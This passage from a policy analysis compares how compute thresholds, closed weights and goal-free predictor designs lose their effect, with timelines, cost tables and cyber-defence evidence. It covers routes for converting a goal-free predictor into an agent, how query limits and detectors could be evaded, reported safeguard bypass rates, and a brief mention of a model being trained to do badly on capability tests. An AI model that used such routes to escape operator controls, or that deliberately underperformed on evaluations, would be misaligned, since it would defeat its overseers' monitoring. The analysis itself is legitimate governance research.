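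Bulut found that most of the variation comes from the model, which is consistent with the view that trained skill matters more than the loop. But stronger models usually have both more knowledge and more practice at taking actions, and his data can't separate the effects of the two.

Retraining is difficult when the model rarely succeeds, because the training signal depends on how each attempt's reward differs from the mean. If all 16 attempts fail in the same way, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds 15.6% of the time has a 93% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. One that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 1.6% chance, so it learns nothing from almost all of its practice. A pure predictor might start near that lower rate on long tasks. The outsider could get around this by running a planning loop first, saving the successful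 attempts, and fine-tuning on them before starting reinforcement learning. Even a crude loop may be enough to get training going.

A converted predictor would probably be useful immediately for tasks that depend on good judgement in a few important decisions, such as choosing which experiment to run next. Matching the best agents at long, unsupervised work would probably take large-scale reinforcement learning. These judgements rest on indirect evidence. The effort that went into LIMI's 78 examples is best treated as a lower limit on the effort conversion takes. A cautious planner should still assume that running an unguarded predictor in a loop will work from the first day, even if only on short tasks.

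### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this by training two models from scratch on the same sources with the same amount of compute. One would be an ordinary language model that learns to continue text. The other would be a predictor trained on contextualised statements, with no reward for consequences. Since nobody has a finished method for contextualising data, the first version would have to use a simplified one, such as attaching an author and date to every claim. Both would then go through the same attempts at conversion:

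- a planning loop in which a fixed, weaker model proposes the actions
- the same loop with proposals drawn from the model under test
- fine-tuning on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 demonstrations
- reinforcement learning with 0.1%, 1% and 10% of the original training compute

Researchers testing these loops need two controls, one in which the weaker model acts alone and one in which the program picks at random among that model's proposals. Without these controls, they could mistake the weaker model's skill for the predictor's. They would also need to test several scaffolds, since a bad one can halve a score, and several model sizes, since Davidson and colleagues note that many enhancements only start to work in large models.

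The tasks should be harmless, range from a few steps to several hundred, and be numerous enough to detect modest differences. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on 15 customer-service tasks. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 27 percentage points, but with so few tasks, chance alone could account for about 13 points. With 500 tasks, the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2 points.

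The key result is how much work it takes to make the converted predictor match an ordinary model that has had extensive reinforcement learning. If a loop or a few hundred demonstrations is enough even for tasks of several hundred steps, then a goal-free design offers almost no protection once outsiders can query the predictor freely. If the predictor needs 10% of its original training compute or more, conversion is a large project that few groups could afford and that regulators might detect. The predictor might also match the ordinary model on short tasks but fall further behind as tasks get longer. The length at which it starts to fail would then show which dangerous projects the design still hinders.

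## Comparing the three on one timescale

The estimates for the three restrictions start from different events. For compute thresholds, the starting point is when somebody first trains a model with a given capability. For closed weights, it is the release of a closed model, and for non-agentic design, it is when an outsider who could convert the model into an agent gets access to it. Working through one scenario puts all three estimates on the same timeline.

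In month 0 a company announces a model that can explain how to break into well-defended computer networks. The company trained it with 10²⁶ FLOP. It keeps the weights on its own servers, and nobody steals them. The law requires developers to test and report models above 10²⁵ FLOP, but doesn't forbid training or publishing them. The model is a goal-free predictor, and outsiders can question it only through a guardrail.

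### Month by month

Rival developers may already have most of what they need, because one with a strong base model can gain a lot from better post-training alone. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, according to Z.ai, GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to post-training. Z.ai announced the new model 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2.

At middle rates, an open-weight model matches the company's model in month 6. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, training the matching model takes about 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is still above the threshold, so its developer has to test and report it. By month 7, someone has the downloaded model carrying out long tasks. In month 12, the compute needed falls to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, and the next developer to build a model with the same capability may not have to test or report it.

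The gap between download and use is based on CAISI (2026), which finished its tests 22 days after GLM-5.2 was released. A criminal group would probably need longer than experienced government testers, although anyone who pays a hosting company could start on the first day. Built-in safeguards would add little delay, because Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests.

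| Event | Fast | Middle | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open-weight model matches the closed one | Month 4 | Month 6 | Month 10 |
| Somebody runs it as an agent on long tasks | Month 4 | Month 7 | Month 12 |
| The threshold stops covering the capability | Month 7 | Month 12 | Month 25 |

The fast column is based on the assumption that the compute needed falls 60× a year and that setting up the agent takes a few days. For the slow column, the assumptions are 3× a year and two months, which is roughly how long Z.ai took over its post-training. The lags of actual open-weight releases cover much of the range used here. Raschka found that Llama 3.1-405B was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Amazon's Ergo 175 days.

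The slow rate for compute has some separate support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) started from METR's measurements of how long a task AI agents can complete, estimated how much of the growth came from extra compute, and credited the rest to better methods. It put the gain from better methods, including post-training, at about 3.5× a year. At that rate, the threshold would last 22 months. However, the estimate of compute's effect comes from only two model families, Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1.

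Nobody converts the company's own predictor into an agent in any of the three cases, because the guardrail holds and the company keeps the weights private. The goal-free design still loses its effect once people can run an equally capable agent from another developer.

### Cost, control and reversal

The compute threshold is the most expensive of the three restrictions to get around. At the prices Erben and colleagues give, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $6 million in month 7, $5 million in month 12 and $4 million in month 25, not counting salaries or failed experiments.

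Once a rival has published its weights, an outsider needs only the hardware to run them. A server with eight H100 chips costs $24 an hour, assuming $3 per chip per hour. Commey (2026) notes in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for Kimi K3, which would cost at least $192 an hour at the same price per chip.

| Restriction | Speed (fast, middle, slow) | Shape of decay | Who controls it | Cost to the person getting round it | Reversibility |
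|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Month 7, 12, 25 | Steady fall in the compute needed | Regulators set the number; researchers everywhere set the pace | $4–6 million for the training run | Regulators can lower the number, but nobody can undo better methods |
| Closed weights | Month 4, 6, 10 | One drop, on the day a rival publishes | The fastest rival publisher | Free download, then roughly $24–192 an hour for hardware | Almost none once copies spread |
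| Goal-free design | Month 4, 7, 12, or the first week if outsiders can query it freely | Sudden, when outsiders get access or a rival agent appears | The operator, until a rival agent appears | Under $1 for a short planning search, $200,000 or far more for retraining | The operator can cut off a customer but can't recall weights |

### What changes the order

The open-weight model arrives before the threshold fails in all three columns. One reason is that the threshold stands still while the budgets of open-weight developers grow. Suppose such a developer can afford *B* FLOP in month 0 and its budget grows by a factor *h* each year, while the compute needed for the capability starts at *C*₀ and falls by a factor *g*. The developer catches up after

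*t* = ln(*C*₀/*B*) / ln(*gh*) years.

If *B* is 10²⁵ FLOP and *h* is 4.5, this happens in month 5 when *g* is 60, month 7 when *g* is 10 and month 11 when *g* is 3. These dates are close to the measured lags, although a different starting budget would change them. A developer whose budget starts at the threshold and keeps growing will always catch up before the threshold stops covering the capability.

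Changing only the rate of algorithmic progress therefore makes less difference than one might expect. With a six-month lag, the compute needed would have to fall by more than 100× a year for the threshold to fail first. With a ten-month lag, about 16× a year, the median in MIRI's analysis, would be enough. But such fast progress is unlikely to coincide with a ten-month lag, because open-weight developers benefit from fast catch-up progress too.

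The order in which the restrictions fail depends most on the estimate of the first model's training compute. If the company had needed only 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold would stop covering the capability in month 4, making it the first restriction to fail instead of the last. If it had needed 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would last until month 24. At the middle rates, the threshold fails first if the model took less than 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Outside estimates of training compute are typically off by a factor of about two, so for a model near that figure, outsiders couldn't tell which restriction would fail first.

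The middle column implies that the open-weight developer uses 3.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but it may need much less. According to data from Epoch AI, Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 142.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, with about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and released it in February 2025. Ninety-three days later, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored 142.2 and was trained with only 4.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was above the threshold, but the updated R1, which anyone could download, was below it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls 10× a year, a model below the threshold should have taken six months to match Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

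This comparison uses only one pair of models, and both scores have error margins of several points. DeepSeek had also finished the base model before Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, so the 93 days don't show how fast training methods improved. The result was similar in January 2026, when Kimi K2.5 used about an 86th of the compute of Grok 4, a model 202 days older, and scored slightly higher. The compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative, and xAI may have used far more than it needed.

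The 12 months in the middle column are therefore best read as an upper limit, because the threshold fails sooner if somebody matches the capability with less than 10²⁵ FLOP within that time.

The company's own decisions could also change the order. If it let customers query the predictor without a guardrail, someone could put it in a planning loop and use it for short tasks in the first week. The goal-free design would then fail before either of the other restrictions.

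### How the decays affect one another

Between months 6 and 12 of the middle case, the threshold still covers the capability, even though anyone can download a model that has it. This can happen because an open-weight developer above the threshold can test its model, report it and then publish it. The EU also requires such developers to reduce systemic risks, which might delay a release. But the threshold's last six months add little protection against this capability, because regulators would be watching for new models while an equally dangerous one was already circulating.

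A ban on training above 10²⁵ FLOP would change the order completely. The company could not legally have built its model, and the capability would first appear when better methods reduced the compute it needed to the threshold. If that compute fell by 2× to 3× a year, the rate that suits a binding cap, this would happen between 25 and 40 months after the capability would have taken 10²⁶ FLOP. The first developer to succeed would be below the threshold and could publish the weights the same day.

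Evidence on how fast methods would improve under a ban is mixed. A ban would stop further gains that depend on large training runs, which make up 88% of the total gains Gundlach and colleagues estimate, measured on a logarithmic scale. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers with fixed compute might develop methods suited to small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Historical rates come from a period of growing budgets, so they may understate how fast methods would improve if researchers had to economise.

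The goal-free design depends on the other two restrictions because, as Bengio and colleagues accept, it needs an operator who controls access, and a stolen or published copy has no such operator.

Even perfect control over the predictor would not keep others from building dangerous agents once training gets cheap enough. By month 12, a group with about $5 million for the final run could train an ordinary agent below the threshold without the predictor. The design would still protect the company's customers from a model with hidden aims.

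If somebody turned the predictor into an agent good at AI research, that agent could find more efficient training methods, which would make every compute threshold fail sooner.

### Barnett's dependency table

*The Closing Window*, published by Peter Barnett of MIRI in August 2026, covers a wider range of such dependencies. Barnett starts from an international ban on training runs above a set size and lists 15 developments that could make it unworkable, such as chip smuggling, distributed training or a breakdown in relations between the United States and China. A table shows which developments may directly cause others and which make others worse.

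Eight of the other 14 developments, including algorithmic progress, may directly cause somebody to develop a "catastrophically dangerous" model. In the table, the only direct cause of such a model's release is its development. Both development and release make it harder to restrict research, since the model might be able to do the research itself. Algorithmic progress also has a single direct cause, the failure of research restrictions, but untracked chips and distributed training make its effects worse.

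| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; developing a dangerous model; releasing one; releasing an autonomous one |
| Difficult | Untracked existing chips; untracked chip production; distributed training; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Subverted chip monitoring; AI companies' influence; states refusing verification; weak deterrence |

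If the company's model counts as catastrophically dangerous, these ratings imply that the worst step comes in month 0, before any of the three restrictions has eroded. Barnett argues that once such a model exists, a government may be unable to prove to others that it has deleted every copy. The weights of the top open models total only about a terabyte, and ordinary training leaves many copies and saved versions on different chips. Governments would then have to monitor the running of models as well as their training. Running is much harder to monitor, because a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train may run on a few.

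All these ratings are Barnett's own judgements. They come with reasons but no probabilities or dates, and there is no survey of other experts to compare them with. The ratings also concern a strict ban that several countries have to verify, so they apply only partly to a law that requires testing and reporting.

The ratings also cover little of what a regulator can do in response to each development. Algorithmic progress and the release of a dangerous model are both rated "almost impossible" to reverse, but a regulator can respond to better algorithms by lowering the compute threshold, at least until it is so low that enforcement becomes unworkable. No comparable adjustment exists for weights that thousands of people have downloaded, so in practice the release of a model is the more permanent loss.

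Goal-free designs have no row of their own, but Barnett's definition of a catastrophically dangerous model includes models that people could modify to cause catastrophic harm. A sufficiently capable predictor with no goals could therefore meet the definition, because an outsider who obtained its weights could retrain it to have goals.

### Reasons to distrust the ranking

The lag figures come from test scores, and evaluators differ on whether hacking lags more or less than overall ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about six months behind closed models overall and four months behind in hacking. Epoch AI, which tested different models, found a longer lag in hacking than on its general index. It also found a lag of about seven months on a test that asks models about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly. None of these tests measures how much harm a model would help somebody do.

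Hacking tests come closest, but they are still simplified. AISI's simulated networks have no defenders responding to the attack, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended company. When a model gets stuck, the results alone don't show whether it lacks hacking skill or can't sustain a long plan. The difference affects the forecast because a better scaffold might fix the second problem without a new model. AISI also warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from its hacking results, so a six-month lag in hacking is a poor guide to the lag in biological weapons capabilities.

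Commey distinguishes three dates: when weights become public, when a particular actor can use an adequate substitute, and when an attack occurs. Between the first and the last, an attacker has to find hardware, choose a target, break in and avoid detection. A model may speed up only some of these steps. The scenario's month 7 is an estimate of when somebody could run an agent on long tasks, and the first serious attack might come much later or never.

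Other routes to a capability could shorten the wait. In Commey's model, each independent route has a constant yearly rate of success, and the rates are added together. As an invented example, suppose an attacker can expect an open-weight equivalent in six months, which is a rate of 2 a year. If buying access through an intermediary adds a rate of 0.5 and theft adds 0.05, the total is 2.55 and the expected wait falls to 4.7 months. A constant rate fits open-weight releases badly, because a rival is less likely to catch up in the first month than in the sixth. Commey's own baseline gives well-resourced attackers a wait of just over a year and ordinary defenders one of about 17 months, but nobody has measured either figure.

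Open weights also help defenders, a benefit that a ranking by failure date leaves out. Commey reports that when Hugging Face investigated a break-in by an AI agent in July 2026, its staff first sent the evidence to commercial models, which refused requests containing real attack commands. The staff completed the analysis by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own hardware, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

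The order also depends on who the outsider is. An intelligence service might steal the weights in month 1, after which neither the threshold nor the open-weight lag would matter to it. A company with a few million dollars could use an open-weight model in month 6 or train its own in month 12. A hobbyist with one graphics card gains nothing in month 6 if the open-weight model needs 64 data-centre chips. Models small enough for home hardware have taken up to a year to match the frontier, so closed weights might hold the hobbyist back until about month 12. The threshold would fail in the same month, but that wouldn't help someone who couldn't pay for a $5 million training run.

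## Renewing a restriction or using the time it buys

At the middle rates in the previous section, all three restrictions fail within a year, partly because nobody changes them. Regulators can move a threshold, developers can hold weights back for longer, and the operator of a predictor can tighten access. Each step takes effort and most only postpone the failure, so some researchers would rather put that effort into preparing for it.

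### Lowering the threshold on a schedule

To keep covering one capability, a threshold that starts at *T*₀ has to fall with the compute needed. After *t* years it should be

*T*(*t*) = *T*₀ / *g*ᵗ.

The table starts from the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and uses the hardware prices from earlier sections to show how much a training run at that threshold costs.

| Time | Threshold at 3× a year | Cost of a run | Threshold at 10× a year | Cost of a run |
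|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁵ | $7 million | 10²⁵ | $7 million |
| 1 year | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $1.7 million | 10²⁴ | $520,000 |
| 2 years | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | $430,000 | 10²³ | $38,000 |
| 3 years | 3.7 × 10²³ | $105,000 | 10²² | $2,800 |

After two years on the faster schedule, testing a model could easily cost more than training it. Nearly every general-purpose model would also fall into the strictest category, systemic risk, because, as Gomes notes, the European Commission's guidelines treat 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose at all. The regulator would then have too many models to examine.

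Lowering a compute threshold on a schedule that is too slow still helps. Suppose a capability initially requires ten times the threshold, and the compute it requires falls 10× a year. A fixed threshold covers it for one year, while a threshold that falls 3× a year covers it for ln 10 / ln(10/3), or about 1.9 years.

Instead of cutting the threshold on a fixed schedule, a regulator could also cut it whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests. The updated DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an eighth of the compute, so this rule would have cut a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to 1.2 × 10²⁴ within 93 days. A single leading model that was trained inefficiently can therefore cause a drastic cut, so it would be sensible to wait for a second model to confirm the gain.

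The regulator also needs the power to act quickly, which the EU's updating clause has not provided in practice. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), published by MIRI, would give that power to the director of a technical body. In an emergency, the director could immediately change a threshold for 30 days. Keeping the change longer would require approval from an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, either of which could veto it.

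### Triggers other than compute

A law could base developers' duties on what their models can do. Developers might have to run a standard set of tests on every model above a low compute threshold and report any model that scores above a set level. This would catch efficient models that a higher compute threshold misses, but only after somebody has trained them. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because tests can miss dangers that nobody has thought of. A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests.

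A trigger based on company size would cover every model from a developer that spends, say, $100 million a year on computing, including small models distilled from large ones. Better algorithms don't erode this trigger in the same way, because a large company that becomes more efficient usually keeps spending. The trigger is a reasonable way to find the first dangerous model but a poor way to find later copies, which smaller companies could make. If a capability costs $70 million today and the compute needed falls 10× a year, it will cost about $5 million in a year, which a company far below the limit could afford.

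### Restricting research that improves efficiency

Scher and colleagues would also slow the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability. Their proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring above 10²². It would restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI, into training across unmonitored sites, and into more efficient AI chips. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. Training runs that need approval could use only techniques on an approved list.

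They consider this necessary because a fixed limit on unmonitored chips gives less protection as the compute needed for a capability falls. The draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored. At half their top speed, 16 of these chips would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, which makes an illegal run impractical. But if the compute needed for a capability falls 3× a year, the limit has to shrink from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years to give the same protection. Soon afterwards, inspectors would have to monitor home computers. If restrictions on research slowed the fall to 1.5× a year, the limit would not have to shrink to one chip for nearly seven years.

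Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which equals almost two years of progress at 3× a year. A similar jump might come with little warning.

The first difficulty is defining what the ban covers. Much recent progress came from better data, and a company that cleans up text for a medical chatbot may find a method that makes every model cheaper to train. The draft counts data curation among the methods used to create frontier models, so the ban could reach ordinary work. Its definition excludes prompting and other techniques that don't change a model's weights, but according to the commentary, the restrictions should cover inference too, so it is unclear whether someone could legally publish a better agent scaffold.

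Enforcement is harder still. Scher and colleagues propose interviewing researchers, tracking where they work, placing auditors in high-risk organisations and protecting whistleblowers. They estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are essential. Inspectors could plausibly keep track of that group, but not of the millions of people with basic technical knowledge. According to the draft's commentary, a few researchers with ordinary hardware might work on a new approach unnoticed.

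Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well because they have strong precedent, while most of the other methods they review need years of development. But neither interviews nor whistleblower programmes solve the problem, raised in *The Closing Window*, that watching human researchers achieves much less if AI systems can do the research, and AI systems already do part of it.

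Governments have restricted dangerous knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, although the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional when private citizens produce the information. But nuclear controls had a physical bottleneck in enriched uranium, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out. AI chips are a similar bottleneck for large training runs, whereas a better training method has no physical bottleneck because it can fit in a short paper. Limits on research would probably slow open publication and funding the most, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments start there.

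### Holding weights back and guarding them

In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually. It might begin with vetted security firms, then sell access through its own servers, and publish the weights last. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish weights only when there is credible evidence that they can control the risks. Built-in safeguards rarely survive determined fine-tuning, so this rule, read strictly, would keep the most dangerous models closed indefinitely.

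Delaying publication by a fixed period is simpler, but the gain depends on competitors. If the leading open-weight developer waits *d* months and the next one is *k* months behind, the public gets the capability later by

min(*d*, *k*) months.

A six-month delay gains only two months if a rival is two months behind, so a legal delay has to bind all the leading publishers, most of whom are in China. A delay also means that developers lose users and outside researchers lose months in which they could have studied the model.

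Developers can slow the theft of a model's weights by capping how much data leaves their servers. At one megabit per second, copying a 1.4-terabyte model takes about 130 days. The same connection can carry roughly 2.7 billion tokens of text a day, at four bytes each, so the cap would hardly affect customers.

It would hardly affect distillation either, since distilling DeepSeek-R1 takes roughly 4 billion tokens, which is less than two days of output over the same connection. To slow distillation, a developer has to limit individual customers. With a limit of a million tokens a day, 44 accounts would need 90 days to collect 4 billion. Opening 44 accounts is easy unless the developer checks identities, and a limit this low would also stop many programmers from using coding agents.

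### Limiting what people can ask a predictor

The operator of a goal-free predictor needs to stop outsiders from using it as the planner in an agent. The obvious controls limit how many questions people can ask and which subjects they can ask about.

Ansari rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or control how people run AI models and finds that the technical basis for 15 is already in commercial use. That finding applies only to users with low to medium capabilities, and only if the company running the model cooperates. A determined user can spread questions over many false accounts, and none of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

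It would be hard to tell a planning loop from honest research by looking at the questions. A hydrologist comparing 20 flood barriers asks how likely each one is to keep a town dry, and a loop choosing among 20 actions sends 20 questions of the same form. The loop might be detectable when its next questions include the result of the action it has just taken, especially if they arrive within minutes. But a laboratory running automated experiments would produce the same pattern.

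A daily limit on questions would often slow legitimate users more than the loops it is meant to stop. Suppose each customer may ask 100 questions a day. A loop that considers 20 options at each step can take five steps a day and finish a 100-step project in 20 days, while a chemist who wants to screen 8,000 compounds needs 80 days. The limit does work against wide searches, since even a pared-down search that looks ten steps ahead takes 920 questions.

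Because dangerous users are rare, most of the customers an automatic detector flags can be innocent. Suppose 100 of 100,000 customers run dangerous loops, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of everyone else. It flags 2,088 customers, of whom only 90, or about 4%, are dangerous. Reviewers could perhaps check all 2,088, but in about 24 of every 25 cases they would be reading an innocent person's questions. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects privacy more directly than monitoring training runs.

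The operator can control who asks questions and what they ask about more reliably than why they ask. It could let anyone ask about established facts, but require a verified identity and a stated project for questions about the effects of an action in a dangerous field. To measure how much more the operator could do, researchers could give the same projects to scientists and to planning loops, then ask reviewers to tell from the logs which produced them. If the reviewers do little better than chance, the operator should rely on vetting customers.

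### Using the time for defence

All these measures delay somebody's access to a capability. On a rival view, delay is worth having only if people use it to prepare.

Pilz and colleagues describe a performance effect in addition to the access effect that erodes restrictions. Cheaper training also lets each developer train a more capable model on the same budget. The largest developers, who tend to discover a dangerous capability first, can therefore stay ahead as it spreads. Defenders can then use those developers' better models against attackers with weaker ones.

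The lead is less useful in two cases. First, followers catch up if performance reaches a ceiling. Software that reads handwritten digits, for example, has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s. The leaders may still have an advantage then because they can run more copies. Second, attack may be easier than defence in some fields. Even with a very good protein model, defenders might not find a cure for a toxin that somebody designed with a worse one.

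The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She distinguishes policies aimed at whichever models are most advanced from those aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because they stay expensive and few. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, so controlling it permanently would become steadily more invasive and less effective. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces in the soil.

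The buffer for a capability is

*B* = date it becomes widely available − date of a clear warning.

Toner would lengthen the buffer with modest delays to open release and with earlier forecasts. The buffer for Claude Mythos Preview's hacking skills was the 4.7 months until GLM-5.3's weights came out. If Anthropic finished Mythos Preview in mid-February, as SemiAnalysis assumed, a warning then would have added about seven weeks to the buffer without delaying any release.

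Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, sort preparations by where they interrupt the path from AI use to harm. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into giving up their passwords. The company can avoid some attacks by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend against others by training staff and letting very few of them open sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. Spare equipment and plans for rapid repair can similarly limit the damage from attacks on power or water supplies.

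Scher and colleagues doubt that adaptation is enough. They argue that advanced AI will almost certainly produce at least one catastrophic technology that people can't defend against in time, and suggest biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defence eventually wins, attackers may be able to use new tools before defenders have repaired their systems. Toner also doesn't expect adaptation to work if several new threats arrive within a few years, and she excludes the danger of AI escaping human control from her argument.

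### Cyber defence in 2026

Hacking is a favourable case for the defence view, because the same model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find it for the software's owner. Anthropic tried to use the buffer this way through Project Glasswing, its programme for giving selected defenders access to Mythos, and it also reported many of the flaws its own staff found.

The models found flaws much faster than people fixed them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public ledger on 2 November, 217 of them marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

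VulnCheck, which sells data on security flaws, makes a harsher comparison than the evidence supports. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's dashboard, which showed that maintainers of open-source software had fixed 629 flaws. Anthropic had reported only 5,087 findings to them, because most findings must first be checked by people and too few are available, so maintainers had fixed about 12% of what they received. The figures also exclude any repairs that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made to their own products.

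Even on the more favorable count, maintainers were fixing flaws too slowly to finish within the buffer. They fixed about 90 a month, and at that rate the other 4,458 would take about four years. The estimate is rough, since many reports were only weeks old and some will turn out to be wrong. The project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports by November and confirmed six as minor flaws.

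A fix in a project's code may also fail to reach its users. *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi* (Bressers, 2026) discusses flaws that developers have fixed in the main version of a program but not in the version people have installed. These flaws used to be very hard to find and are now easy to find. A public fix shows an attacker where to look, and GLM-5.3 has already turned fixes for Firefox into working attacks.

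These flaws appear to have done little damage so far. VulnCheck found that attackers had used two of the 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic. Valsorda (2026), who used to lead security for the programming language Go, suggests a possible reason in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*. He thinks attackers probably have the same trouble as defenders in working out which of a model's findings are real. But an attacker can stop after finding one flaw that works, while a maintainer has to check them all.

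The buffer helped defenders find flaws, but they still had too few people to deal with what they found. Better filtering would help. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Cornelißen, who runs a small scanning service that checks every finding before reporting it, says projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. Governments and companies that want to use the next buffer should pay for checking and repair before it begins, because four or five months is too short to recruit and train the people to do this work.

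### The case for open weights

Restrictions also keep capable models from people who would use them well. A small hospital was unlikely to be among Anthropic's selected partners, but with a downloadable model it can search its own systems for flaws without sending confidential data to anyone. Bernardi and colleagues add that open release lets outsiders examine models and spreads decisions about AI more widely. They think better defences would make it safer to publish more.

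Gomes makes the argument for poorer countries. He cites a study that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. Governments elsewhere can run a small downloaded model on ordinary servers or send their citizens' data to a foreign company. If developers withhold weights, these governments have only the second option.

His evidence that restrictions push people towards unsupervised providers includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence supports the claim only indirectly, since it concerns export controls and workplace bans. Someone who can't download one model will often download another. The argument about dependence on foreign companies is stronger and doesn't need this evidence.

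Gomes prefers hardware safeguards. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that one design could be ready to fit to existing chips in under two years, but it would have no effect on chips that nobody had found and modified. Gomes also considers a compromise in which governments restrict some models and subsidise monitored cloud access to them. This would leave users dependent on a foreign provider, but it could start much sooner than the hardware safeguards. A government that delays the release of a dangerous model could pay for such access during the delay, so that hospitals and public agencies can use the model to repair their systems before attackers can download it.
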